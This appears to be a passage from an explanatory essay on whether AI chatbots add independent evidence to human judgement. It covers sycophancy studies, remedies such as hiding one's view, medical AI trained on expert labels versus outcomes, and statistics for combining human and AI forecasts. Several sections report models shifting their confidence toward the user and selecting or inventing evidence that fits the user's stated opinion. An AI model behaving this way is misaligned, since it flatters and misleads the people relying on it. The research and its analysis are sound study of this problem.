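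A model can also shift its confidence without changing sides. For *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote prompts about 349 propositions in which the user sounded from sceptical to convinced. AI judges then estimated how confident each prompt and reply sounded. With these estimates converted to log-odds, the score is 100 times the slope of the reply's confidence on the user's. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol 7, Gemini 3.7 Flash 16 and GLM-5.2 28. At a score of 28, if a reply sounds 50% confident when the user sounds 50% confident, it would sound about 65% confident when the user sounds 90% confident.

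All 18 models scored higher when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign or a report. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and GLM-5.2's to 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks for which accuracy clearly mattered. A doctor who asks for a report explaining why a patient can safely go home should therefore be cautious about treating it as a second opinion.

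### What happens to a reasonable believer?

A sycophantic source can also influence someone through the evidence it selects. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a person who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets back an example that fits it. The person reasons correctly by Bayes' theorem but takes the example for a fair sample of the world. Averaged over the hypotheses the person might have stated and the examples the chatbot might have given, the person's belief in any hypothesis h does not change:

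Σ p(h | d) × p(d) = p(h)

Here d is an example, p(d) is how likely the person already thought it was, and the sum runs over all the examples. The chatbot's examples follow the person's expectations instead of the facts, so the calculation doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. But a person who keeps asking about one hypothesis will grow steadily more certain of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed another sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers that increase by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. With the default chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average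 confidence fell by 57 points, which was reasonable because most people were still wrong. When the chatbot was instructed to flatter, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than flattery, and checking whether the examples were true would not have helped.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and in each of 100 rounds states an opinion, choosing each side as often as their current confidence in it suggests. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. Some replies are impartial. In the others, which are sycophantic, the chatbot picks or invents whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just stated. When every reply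 was impartial, the user almost never became at least 99% confident of the false claim. This was significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of all conversations when every reply was.

Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. The problem also persisted when the user knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. Such a user was more vulnerable to selected truths than to fabricated evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

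The paper's title overstates this problem for informed users. Someone who starts undecided and reasons correctly about how the chatbot chooses its replies has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% confident of the false claim, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy they thought possible. Most of the danger comes from treating a sycophantic source as impartial, as the user in the example did when they reached 95% confidence instead of 76%. But real users don't know the right likelihood ratio and can't learn it from a general warning.

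### Does it help to hide one's view?

An AI's agreement is much stronger evidence when the user hasn't told it their view. Suppose the AI in the opening example is right nine times in ten when it hears no opinion, and its errors are otherwise unrelated to the user's. A user who doesn't state their view can then be 95% confident in that view after the AI agrees.

Experiments support this remedy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 debatable questions and on statements of the same claims. Two AI graders found almost no sycophancy in replies to the questions and much more in replies to the statements. Sycophancy was higher still when the user said they believed the statement or were convinced of it. Turning a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It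 worked best when a separate model did the rewording, so that the answering model never saw the original statement. Because the questions had no clear right answers, the experiment did not show that the replies became more accurate.

The wording of a question can reveal the user's view even if the user doesn't state it. A patient who asks "Is it asthma?" has suggested a diagnosis, which they could avoid by asking "What could cause these symptoms?" The patient should leave out only their own conclusion and still report their symptoms and test results. Making the model less responsive to all input would be a poor substitute for this. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against deferring to the user also made models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

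The evidence for starting a fresh session is less direct. Manoranjan and colleagues found that most changes of diagnosis came after the patient's first objection, so it makes sense to record the model's first answer before arguing with it. A fresh session removes the earlier argument but may still load a stored profile, so the user should switch memory off too.

A user who has already revealed a view can ask the question in two separate sessions, saying in one that the claim is true and in the other that it is false. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that are identical except that the user is certain of opposite things. Suppose the user tries this with the AI that gives way to two thirds of the users who contradict it. If it calls the claim true both times, the ratio is 9 again and the user's confidence in the claim should rise from 70% to 95%. If it calls the claim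 false both times, their confidence should fall to 21%. If it agrees with the stated view both times, as it will two thirds of the time, their confidence should stay at 70%. This assumes that the AI's underlying answer stays the same and that it gives way as readily to people who are right as to people who are wrong.

Models sometimes give contradictory answers. In an example from *FramingQA* (2026), a model answered yes when asked whether a legal question was about courts, and yes again when asked to confirm that it was not about courts. Parikh found that models sometimes reject both options when they are declining to choose, so two answers of "no" can also be uninformative.

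All three remedies address only what the user tells the model, not errors that both learned from the same sources. Suppose that a third of the user's mistakes come from a popular error that the model also absorbed in training, and that the model is otherwise right nine times in ten. It will then agree with 40% of the user's mistakes, even if the user reveals nothing, starts a fresh session and asks both ways. Its agreement justifies a confidence of 84%, instead of the 95% it would justify without the shared error.

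## Does an AI trained on human text inherit human errors?

A model can make the same mistakes as a user even if the user hides their view from it, because both learned from other people. How many mistakes they share depends largely on whether training rewarded the model for matching what people say or for being correct.

### Opinions and outcomes

Human judgement enters a model through the text it learns to predict, the ratings that people give its answers, and labels supplied by experts. The idea that models pick up popular falsehoods from text goes back to TruthfulQA (2021), a set of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Experts label thousands of examples, such as scans, by recording what they see, and the model learns to give the same answers. The labels may come from only a few experts, so a model can pick up the habits of one hospital even if those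 habits don't appear in the wider literature.

Other kinds of training don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A developer can use tasks that a program can check, or recorded outcomes, such as whether patients with normal-looking scans later developed cancer. A model could also learn from the results of experiments, or from new measurements that nobody has interpreted yet.

People can also report outcomes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, distinguish an expert who judges a cake recipe in advance from someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted. For asthma, the equivalents would be a doctor who approves of a diagnosis and a patient who reports whether the treatment helped. The patient's report is better evidence about the diagnosis, although patients sometimes recover for other reasons.

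Giving a model new data when it answers differs from training it on outcomes. A chatbot that reads a patient's new test results has evidence that no textbook contained, but it still interprets the results using rules it learned in training. If those rules are mistaken, the new data may not correct them.

### Training on readings or on biopsies

Suppose an AI looks for cancer on scans, where 85 of every 100 cancers are easy to see and the other 15 are of a faint kind that all radiologists mistake for healthy tissue. Each radiologist finds 80 of the easy cancers and misses the other five through lapses of attention.

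A developer could train the AI on radiologists' readings. Different radiologists miss different plain cancers, so most of the labels for plain cancers are right, and the AI can learn to find all 85. It would then be better than any of the radiologists, just as Dawn was right more often than any of her three friends when she adopted their majority view. But the radiologists all labelled the faint cancers "healthy", so the AI learns that healthy tissue looks like this, and readings from another thousand radiologists would only reinforce the mistake.

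The developer could instead train the AI on biopsy results, which come from examining tissue under a microscope. The faint cancers would then be labeled "cancer". If these cancers leave any trace on a scan, even one that no radiologist has noticed, the AI can learn to recognize it. Suppose it finds 10 of the 15.

Suppose a radiologist sees no cancer on a patient's scan, but one in ten such patients has cancer anyway. Each AI also clears 95% of the healthy patients whom the radiologist cleared. Among patients whose cancer the radiologist missed, the AI trained on readings clears 75% and the AI trained on biopsies clears 25%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the patient being healthy is therefore 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3, for an all-clear from the AI trained on readings, and 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, for one from the AI trained on biopsies.

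| Reader | Plain cancers found (of 85) | Faint cancers found (of 15) | Chance of cancer if the radiologist and this AI both see none |
|---|---|---|---|
| radiologist alone | 80 | 0 | 10% |
| AI trained on readings | 85 | 0 | 8% |
| AI trained on biopsies | 85 | 10 | 3% |

The AI trained on radiologists' readings would beat every radiologist in an accuracy test, but its all-clear gives little further reassurance to a patient whom a radiologist has already cleared.

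Training an AI on biopsy results corrects doctors' blind spot only if the biopsied patients include those whose cancers doctors tend to miss. Doctors usually biopsy what looks suspicious on a scan. If they never biopsy the faint cancers, the AI has no results from those cancers to learn from, and it inherits the blind spot through the choice of patients rather than through the labels.

Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, made a similar comparison for prostate cancer. They trained AI systems on MRI scans of 75 men who later had their prostates removed, so a pathologist could look for cancer in the whole organ, including places that radiologists had passed over. Some systems learned from radiologists' outlines of the tumours and others from pathology labels, which came either from the pathologist or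 from a program that reads tissue slides. In the test group, the average volume of the tumours radiologists outlined was only about 68% of the average for the pathologist's outlines. Across the training and test groups, 11% of the men had clinically significant cancer but no radiologist's outline.

The researchers then tested the systems on 40 other men who had undergone the same operation, using the pathologist's labels as the right answers. They scored each system by how reliably it ranked areas with cancer above areas without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of four network designs scored 0.87 when trained on the radiologists' labels, 0.90 when trained on the pathologist's and 0.92 when trained on one set of the program's. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and one of the other designs did slightly better with the radiologists' labels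 than with the pathologist's. The researchers had used pathology to remove the radiologists' false alarms before training, so the comparison probably understates how much error radiologists' labels can pass on.

The system that learned from radiologists also scored higher than the radiologists' own outlines, which scored between 0.75 and 0.84 against the pathology labels. Training may have averaged out some of the radiologists' lapses, but graded ratings also tend to score better than all-or-nothing outlines.

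In a second group of 275 men, the order reversed, with the system that had learned from radiologists scoring 0.84 and the one that had learned from the pathologist scoring 0.81. But the right answers for this group came from biopsies of areas that radiologists had already found suspicious, so if a system had found a cancer they missed, the test would have counted it as a mistake. Answers that depend on experts' judgments can therefore hide the advantage of training on outcomes.

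Pathologists' labels are also human judgements, but pathologists judge tissue, so their mistakes have different causes from mistakes in reading scans. Labels can also come from later diagnoses, which no expert could have given at the time of the scan. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* describes a 2022 study that trained classifiers on CT scans taken before patients were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and on scans of similar people without it. The best classifier correctly identified 95% of the pre-diagnosis scans and 90% of the others, and it told the two groups apart better than two radiologists did.

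### Do people and AI miss the same things?

If an AI inherits human errors, it should tend to be wrong on the same cases as people, but these cases are hard to count. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 309 cancers that an AI, radiologists or both detected on mammograms. Both found 205, only the AI found 66 and only the radiologists found 38. The AI and radiologists clearly complement each other, but we can't tell from these counts whether their errors are related, because the figures exclude cancers that both missed. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about 66 × 38/205 = 12 such cancers. A much larger number would mean that they tend to miss the same ones.

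AI and human readers can also miss cancers for different reasons. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that only the human readers missed had a median size of 21 mm, compared with 9 mm for those that only the AI missed. The human readers seem to have overlooked many visible cancers. The AI more often rated a cancer as not suspicious enough, sometimes by a small margin. An AI like this could be a useful check on human lapses even if it had learned some of its standards from people.

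*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on 433 short problems about everyday events. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, but people and models both tend to say warmer. The particular object mattered a great deal, with 79% of people answering correctly when the problem was about coffee and fewer than 1% when it was about stew. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a problem again, so the mistakes were not just slips.

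The problems fell into 11 categories, each asked in two ways, making 22 conditions. The model that most resembled people, gemma-4-12b, tended to do poorly in the same conditions as people (a correlation of 0.89). In 15 of the 22, its answers matched individual participants' answers about as closely as participants' answers matched each other. Asking this model about problems like these would therefore be much like asking another person.

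Probably nobody has written that stew on a table warms up when the stove is on. The models are more likely to have learned that stew, stoves and warmth go together, so they share a habit of thought with people more than a false statement. Studdiford and Lupyan found evidence for this by switching off parts of the models. The models' answers became much less like people's without the parts that responded to particular objects, and removing the parts that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of", had less effect.

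However, gemma-4-12b, the closest match to people out of 46 models, was right only 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 90%, and their answers were less like people's because they avoided many human mistakes. Newer models are stronger still. Weak models therefore seem more likely than strong ones to repeat popular mistakes, at least on problems like these. The results also don't prove that models inherit these mistakes from people, since both could have developed the same shortcut separately. But shared mistakes are equally harmful to someone who wants a second opinion, whether or not the model inherited them.

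### The same kind of mistake on different questions

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers themselves in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The human answers came from a collection covering more than 1,700 people. The machine answers came from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at low, medium and high effort.

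For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that solved it correctly. For every wrong answer, a language model suggested changes to a few lines of the program, and the researchers kept a changed program only if it produced that exact answer or, on larger grids, one very close to it. They found such a program for 49% of the human errors they tried to model and for 51% to 63% of the machine errors, depending on the model and its effort setting. These programs are possible explanations of the errors, but they don't show how the person or model arrived at the answer.

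People and models made similar mistakes. Both tended to use rules simpler than the right one, and some of these rules fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was using the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost object when the rule was to recolour the rarest. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the programs reproduced and between 43% and 64% of the machine errors.

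LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from a program whether a person or a model had made the error. They used 56 puzzles on which people and both models, at every setting, had made mistakes. A classifier's score was the probability that it would rank a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall, and 0.68 to 0.77 on errors from model settings that were less accurate than people. On errors from settings that were more accurate than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. This may be partly because the more accurate models made fewer errors for the classifiers to learn from.

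These results suggest that a strong model's mistake can look much like a person's. But people and models mostly failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82.

A model will confirm a user's mistake only if it goes wrong on the same question and gives the same wrong answer. On the grid puzzles, models and people often go wrong on different questions, so a model could be a useful check on a person even though its errors are of a familiar kind. On the everyday problems, gemma-4-12b often went wrong on the same questions as people, and it then gave the same wrong answer because there was only one. The difference may be because familiar words such as "stew" and "stove" suggest the wrong answer in everyday problems, while a grid of coloured squares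 has few such associations. If so, we should expect more inherited error on topics that people write about a lot and rarely check.

### Are models summaries of human culture?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarizes what many authors have written. Both summaries lose detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

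If this is right, a model that agrees with the consensus is mostly repeating it. The view also predicts that models will be least accurate in situations that are rare in their data or completely new, because training aims at good performance on average. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, adds that a model may give no sign that it is in such a situation. A patient with an unusual illness could therefore get an answer that fits a common one, stated as confidently as usual.

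A summary can still be more accurate than the people it summarizes, as the AI trained on radiologists' readings was. Farrell and colleagues also think models could reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual can see, so their view allows for discoveries, as long as the text already contains the material for them.

Farrell and colleagues go too far when they write that models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and "simply sample and generate text and images". Whether or not a model has a conception of truth, training can reward it for true answers where a program can check them, and models have since found computer-checked proofs that were not in any text. Farrell and colleagues accept that a future system could seek the truth for itself, but in 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human abilities. The follow-up essay focuses on language models and sets aside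 scientific uses of AI such as protein folding. The idea of a summary works best for questions where a model has had little to learn from except what people wrote and which answers they preferred.

### Does learning from outcomes free a model?

Silver and Sutton agree that a model trained only on human data is limited in this way. They argue that a model learning from raters can't discover a strategy the raters fail to appreciate. They suggest that an AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton expect an AI that can't run such tests to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

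Human text contains measurements and objections as well as conclusions, so a model trained on it could detect that a popular belief conflicts with published data. But if training rewards the model only for predicting what people write, it may still repeat the belief.

Their best example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a system that learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof was rewarded only for proofs the checker accepted, so it could not earn a reward by repeating a mistaken belief held by mathematicians.

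Few other subjects have such a checker. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from signals such as resting heart rate, sleep and activity. These are facts about the patient, not opinions, but someone has to decide whether they are the right ones, and an assistant might improve all three while missing a serious illness. Silver and Sutton would also let users' satisfaction adjust how the assistant weighs these signals. This could keep the assistant useful, but it would also make it depend on opinion again and might make it sycophantic.

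Training on outcomes in one subject might also correct errors in another. DeepSeek-R1 provides some evidence for this. Silver and Sutton cite its developer's claim that the model developed its own problem-solving strategies when given the right incentives. It was also the most accurate on everyday problems of the models that Studdiford and Lupyan singled out. But it differs from the weaker models in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to this kind of training. Reasoning for longer clearly helped GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 25% of the grid puzzles at low effort and 72% at high effort, but using the wrong feature made up a larger share of its remaining errors at high effort.

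There is also some evidence that biases from early training persist. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the later training data of two models that had first learned from different text. They then tested for 32 biases known from human psychology, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. The models' patterns of bias depended more on the text they had first learned from than on the later data. But both models were small and old by today's standards, and the later data consisted of instructions with example answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well extensive training on outcomes would remove the same biases.

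In their original versions, one of the two models, T5, showed the usual human preference for certain gains over risky ones, while the other, OLMo, leaned toward risky ones. We therefore can't assume that a model shares a particular human error just because people wrote its training text.

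## What does an AI add once human judgement is known?

Anyone with a record of past questions, forecasts and outcomes can measure how much a model adds to human judgement. They predict the outcomes from the human and AI forecasts together, then check on new questions whether including the AI's forecasts makes the predictions more accurate. This test is useful because it is hard to predict from a model's training how many errors it shares with people.

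### Testing two forecasts together

In a prediction market, people bet on whether events will happen, and the price serves as a forecast. Suppose a market gives each of 1,000 events a 70% chance. An AI that has not seen the price gives half of them 80% and the other half 60%. If 74% of the first half happen and 66% of the second half, the AI's forecasts contain information that the market price lacks. The best combined forecasts are 74% and 66%, which are 40% of the way from the market's forecast to the AI's, so the AI has a weight of 0.4.

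The AI should get this weight even though it is less accurate than the market. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here the market scores 0.210, the AI 0.212 and the combination 0.208.

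If 70% of the events in each half had happened, the AI's weight would be zero, because its disagreements with the market would be unrelated to what happened. The same was true of the colleague who chose which of the doctor's diagnoses to endorse based on mood, since those endorsements were unrelated to whether the diagnoses were right.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general formula. If the combined forecast is market + λ × (AI − market), the best weight is

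λ = − average of [(AI − market) × (market − outcome)] / average of (AI − market)²

The best weight on the AI's forecast is positive if the AI tends to be above the market when the market is too low and below it when the market is too high. Large disagreements alone do not justify giving the AI weight. If the AI tends to disagree in the wrong direction, the best weight is negative, which means moving the market's forecast away from the AI's.

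Analysts should estimate the AI's weight using one set of questions and test it on another, because chance alone will nearly always give the AI a nonzero weight on the first set. They should also correct any habitual bias in the human forecasts first. Otherwise, an AI that only exaggerated the market price could receive weight because the market was too cautious.

Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast. Most forecasts came from prediction markets and groups of forecasters, and 520 came from statistical models. Four openly available language models made forecasts without seeing the existing ones or searching the web. The best model scored 0.095, which was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score of 0.076 after correction. But adding the four models' forecasts to the existing ones, with weights estimated only from questions that had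 already been settled, improved the score to 0.073, a gain of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

The models added least on questions where many people had already contributed. Their combined weight was 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the largest source of questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this pattern if a model's forecast is like Dawn's majority answer, which is less useful to someone who has already heard from more of her friends.

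It is still uncertain whether the gain will last. On 1,173 later questions it was about the same size, but the confidence interval included zero. The four models were also weak by current standards. A stronger model with web access could add more, or less if it mostly found the same news as the traders.

### When does averaging help?

A simpler way to use two sources is to average them. Suppose an estate agent and an AI both estimate house prices, with typical errors of $10,000 and $12,500, and neither is too high or too low on average. Whether the AI can improve on the agent's estimate depends on their error correlation, which is how closely their errors rise and fall together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly in step).

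Some weighted average of the two estimates will beat the better source if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 0.8 here. This is because when the agent is $1,000 too high, the AI is on average $1,250 times the error correlation too high. If the correlation is 0.5, the AI is on average only $625 too high, so moving towards its estimate corrects part of the agent's mistake. At 0.8, the AI is also $1,000 too high on average, so moving towards its estimate doesn't help. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves this rule, building on a method for choosing weights that *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits to Bates and Granger in 1969.

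| Error correlation | Best weight on the AI | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | $7,800 | $8,000 |
| 0.5 | 29% | $9,400 | $9,800 |
| 0.7 | 15% | $9,900 | $10,400 |
| 0.8 | 0% | $10,000 | $10,700 |

A plain average, which gives both sources equal weight, helps only under a stricter condition. If the larger typical error is k times the smaller, the error correlation must be below (3 − k²)/(2k), which is 0.575 in this example. Once k is more than about 1.73, the correlation must be negative.

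Elliott (2011) points out in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that simple averages have often done better in practice than optimal weights. The usual explanation is that people have to estimate the weights from limited data, and the errors in these estimates can outweigh the gain from weighting. A simple average is a sensible choice when two sources are about equally accurate and their track record is short.

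Combining human and AI judgements can do harm when one source is much better. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models ranked 30 live projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74 with the final results. The best of three business-school-trained experts reached 0.45. Combining the two rankings gave 0.67, which is much better than the expert alone but worse than the model alone. If the combination weighted them equally, these figures imply that the two rankings correlated with each other at about 0.58. Even the best weights would then have raised the model's score by less than 0.01. These estimates are rough, because 30 projects is a small sample and the researchers identified the best model and the best expert only after the results were in.

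### What does an error correlation of 0.77 mean?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across pairs, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after excluding the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

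This conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would both have an error of −0.5 when the event happened and +0.5 when it did not. Their errors would correlate perfectly even if the forecasters had never read the same text.

The errors of forecasters who know something also correlate. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each give every event a probability of either 70% or 30%. Each is on the right side 70% of the time, and their verdicts are conditionally independent, so one forecaster's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. Their errors, measured as the outcome minus the forecast probability, still correlate at 0.84. In general, if such forecasters are right with probability p and state their confidence accurately, the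 correlation is 4p(1 − p), which falls to 0.64 when p is 80% and 0.36 when p is 90%.

On the questions they had probably not seen, the three models had Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25, and the forecasters who are right 70% of the time would score 0.21. Models this inaccurate could therefore have highly correlated errors without depending on each other. They probably did depend on each other to some extent, because Spiro found them overconfident, and overconfidence lowers the correlation we should expect from independent forecasters. If the two forecasters said 90% or 10% but were right only 70% of the time, the expected correlation would be 0.46. But we cannot tell from the models' correlation of 0.77 alone how much of their training they shared. Spiro also contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. This comparison is fair only if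 the human figures used the same definition of error and equally hard questions.

Averaging three equally accurate models whose errors correlate at 0.77 gives a mean squared error only about 15% lower than that of a single model. However, averaging can waste information. If the two independent forecasters both say 70%, their average is 70%, but the event is 84% likely.

How much an AI adds to the Metaculus crowd's forecast depends partly on how the models' errors correlate with the crowd's, which Spiro does not report. The crowd was much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best model. The crowd's typical error was therefore about 0.7 times Claude's (√(0.084/0.161)). A suitably weighted average of the two could have beaten the crowd alone if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.7, and a plain average could have done so if it was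 below about 0.4. Spiro advises forecasters to seek out other people's views and data on how often similar events happen, rather than consult an AI. This may be good advice, but the correlations among the models do not establish it.

### Do human forecasts already contain the AI's?

If forecasters consult a model before they answer, their forecasts already include some of its information, so adding the model's own answer contributes less. Spiro's second study looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

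The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but it also moved towards the truth, as we would expect when people read the news. After Spiro allowed for this, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the way towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so it is weak evidence of no effect.

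The timing is a further problem, because nobody could have consulted GPT-4o or the other two models in early 2023, before their release. The study could detect an influence only if the ChatGPT of that time would have given similar forecasts to theirs. It is also weak evidence about forecasters today, who have had years to get used to better models.

In a third study, Spiro tested whether people and models are biased on the same topics. He measured bias on each of five topics by subtracting the share of events that happened from the average forecast. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's biases closely resembled the models' (r = 0.87). Both overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models learned these biases from human writing. On questions settled later, the resemblance disappeared (r = −0.28), although the change was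 not statistically significant.

Five topics are too few to support much of a conclusion. Without technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period, the correlation would be 0.55. Shared outcomes are also a problem, because if by chance unusually few of the technology events happened, both the crowd and the models would appear to have overestimated their likelihood. The models' figures seem to cover both periods, with about three quarters of the questions coming from the earlier one, so shared outcomes could explain why the resemblance was strong before ChatGPT and weak afterwards. This study is only slight evidence that models inherit human biases in forecasting, though they may well do so.

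### Diagnosis, research and screening

Medical diagnosis provides better evidence about what an AI adds to experts. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. The doctors had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and each model listed its five most likely ones. A diagnosis scored more points the higher it was on a list and the more accurate the list's source was. The researchers estimated the sources' accuracy on a fifth of the cases and tested the combinations on the rest.

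Adding a model improved the results of single doctors and almost always improved those of groups. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually helped a little. Adding either of the two best models to a group helped more than adding another doctor. Adding doctors also improved the models' results, although most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor.

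The doctors' and models' errors overlapped only partly. The most accurate model listed the right diagnosis in 66% of cases. The published percentages imply that it did so in about 80% of the cases an individual doctor got right and 51% of those the doctor missed. Both figures would be 66% if the model's errors were unrelated to the doctor's. Doctors and the model therefore tended to miss the same cases, but the model still got about half of the doctors' missed cases right. A doctor and a model that were both wrong were also less likely to rank the same wrong diagnosis first than two models that were both wrong.

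These gains may be larger than a hospital could expect. The editors who selected the cases may have preferred instructive ones and left out many that were very common or very difficult, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit. The models are also old, and a current one would probably help a doctor more, though a doctor's input might improve its results less.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed human experts and three Llama 2 models pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and asked them to pick the real one. The researchers then combined the choices to predict the right answer, giving more weight to confident ones. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, but adding a person made the predictions more accurate for every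 model and every group of models. A model paired with a person also did better than a model paired with another model, perhaps because the three models came from one family and had difficulty with similar cases.

In this experiment, adding a person no longer reliably helped when the researchers ignored how confident each source was. A verdict without a confidence level can therefore leave out much of the useful information a source has, so a doctor who asks an AI for a diagnosis should also ask how likely it is to be correct.

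In cancer screening, we also need to count false alarms. In the mammogram study described earlier, the AI found 66 breast cancers that radiologists had missed, but an AI that flagged every woman would have found them too. To measure what the AI adds, we need to know how often it flags women with and without cancer among those whom radiologists have cleared. Suppose it flags half of those who have cancer and 5% of those who do not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If one in 1,000 cleared women has cancer, only about 1% of the women it flags will have it. A hospital would have to decide whether finding these cancers was worth the extra examinations.

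People's judgements can also improve after they use an AI even if the AI adds no information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. The experiment did not establish why. The assistant may have supplied useful facts, or discussing the question may have made people think harder. Comparing forecasts that people and the AI made separately avoids this ambiguity.

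### Forecasts by an AI that has seen the price

Market prices are a demanding test of an AI, because they already combine the judgements of many people with money at stake. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news and combines several of its own forecasts. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the AI had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the price's 0.111. A combination of the two that gave the AI a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight was 0.12 to 0.47, which may be somewhat too narrow because the questions came from only 322 markets, each used at five dates.

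On another set of 76 market questions, the AI's weight was 0.87 and the price's only 0.14, probably because the AI had already used the price. Its score on these questions was 0.075, which matches the version of the system that had seen the price. The version without the price scored 0.085.

An AI that has seen the market price can also look skilful without having any insight, since it can match the market's accuracy by repeating the price. Alur and colleagues point out that an earlier AI system had the price and scored 0.109 on these questions, when copying the price would have given it a better score of 0.096.

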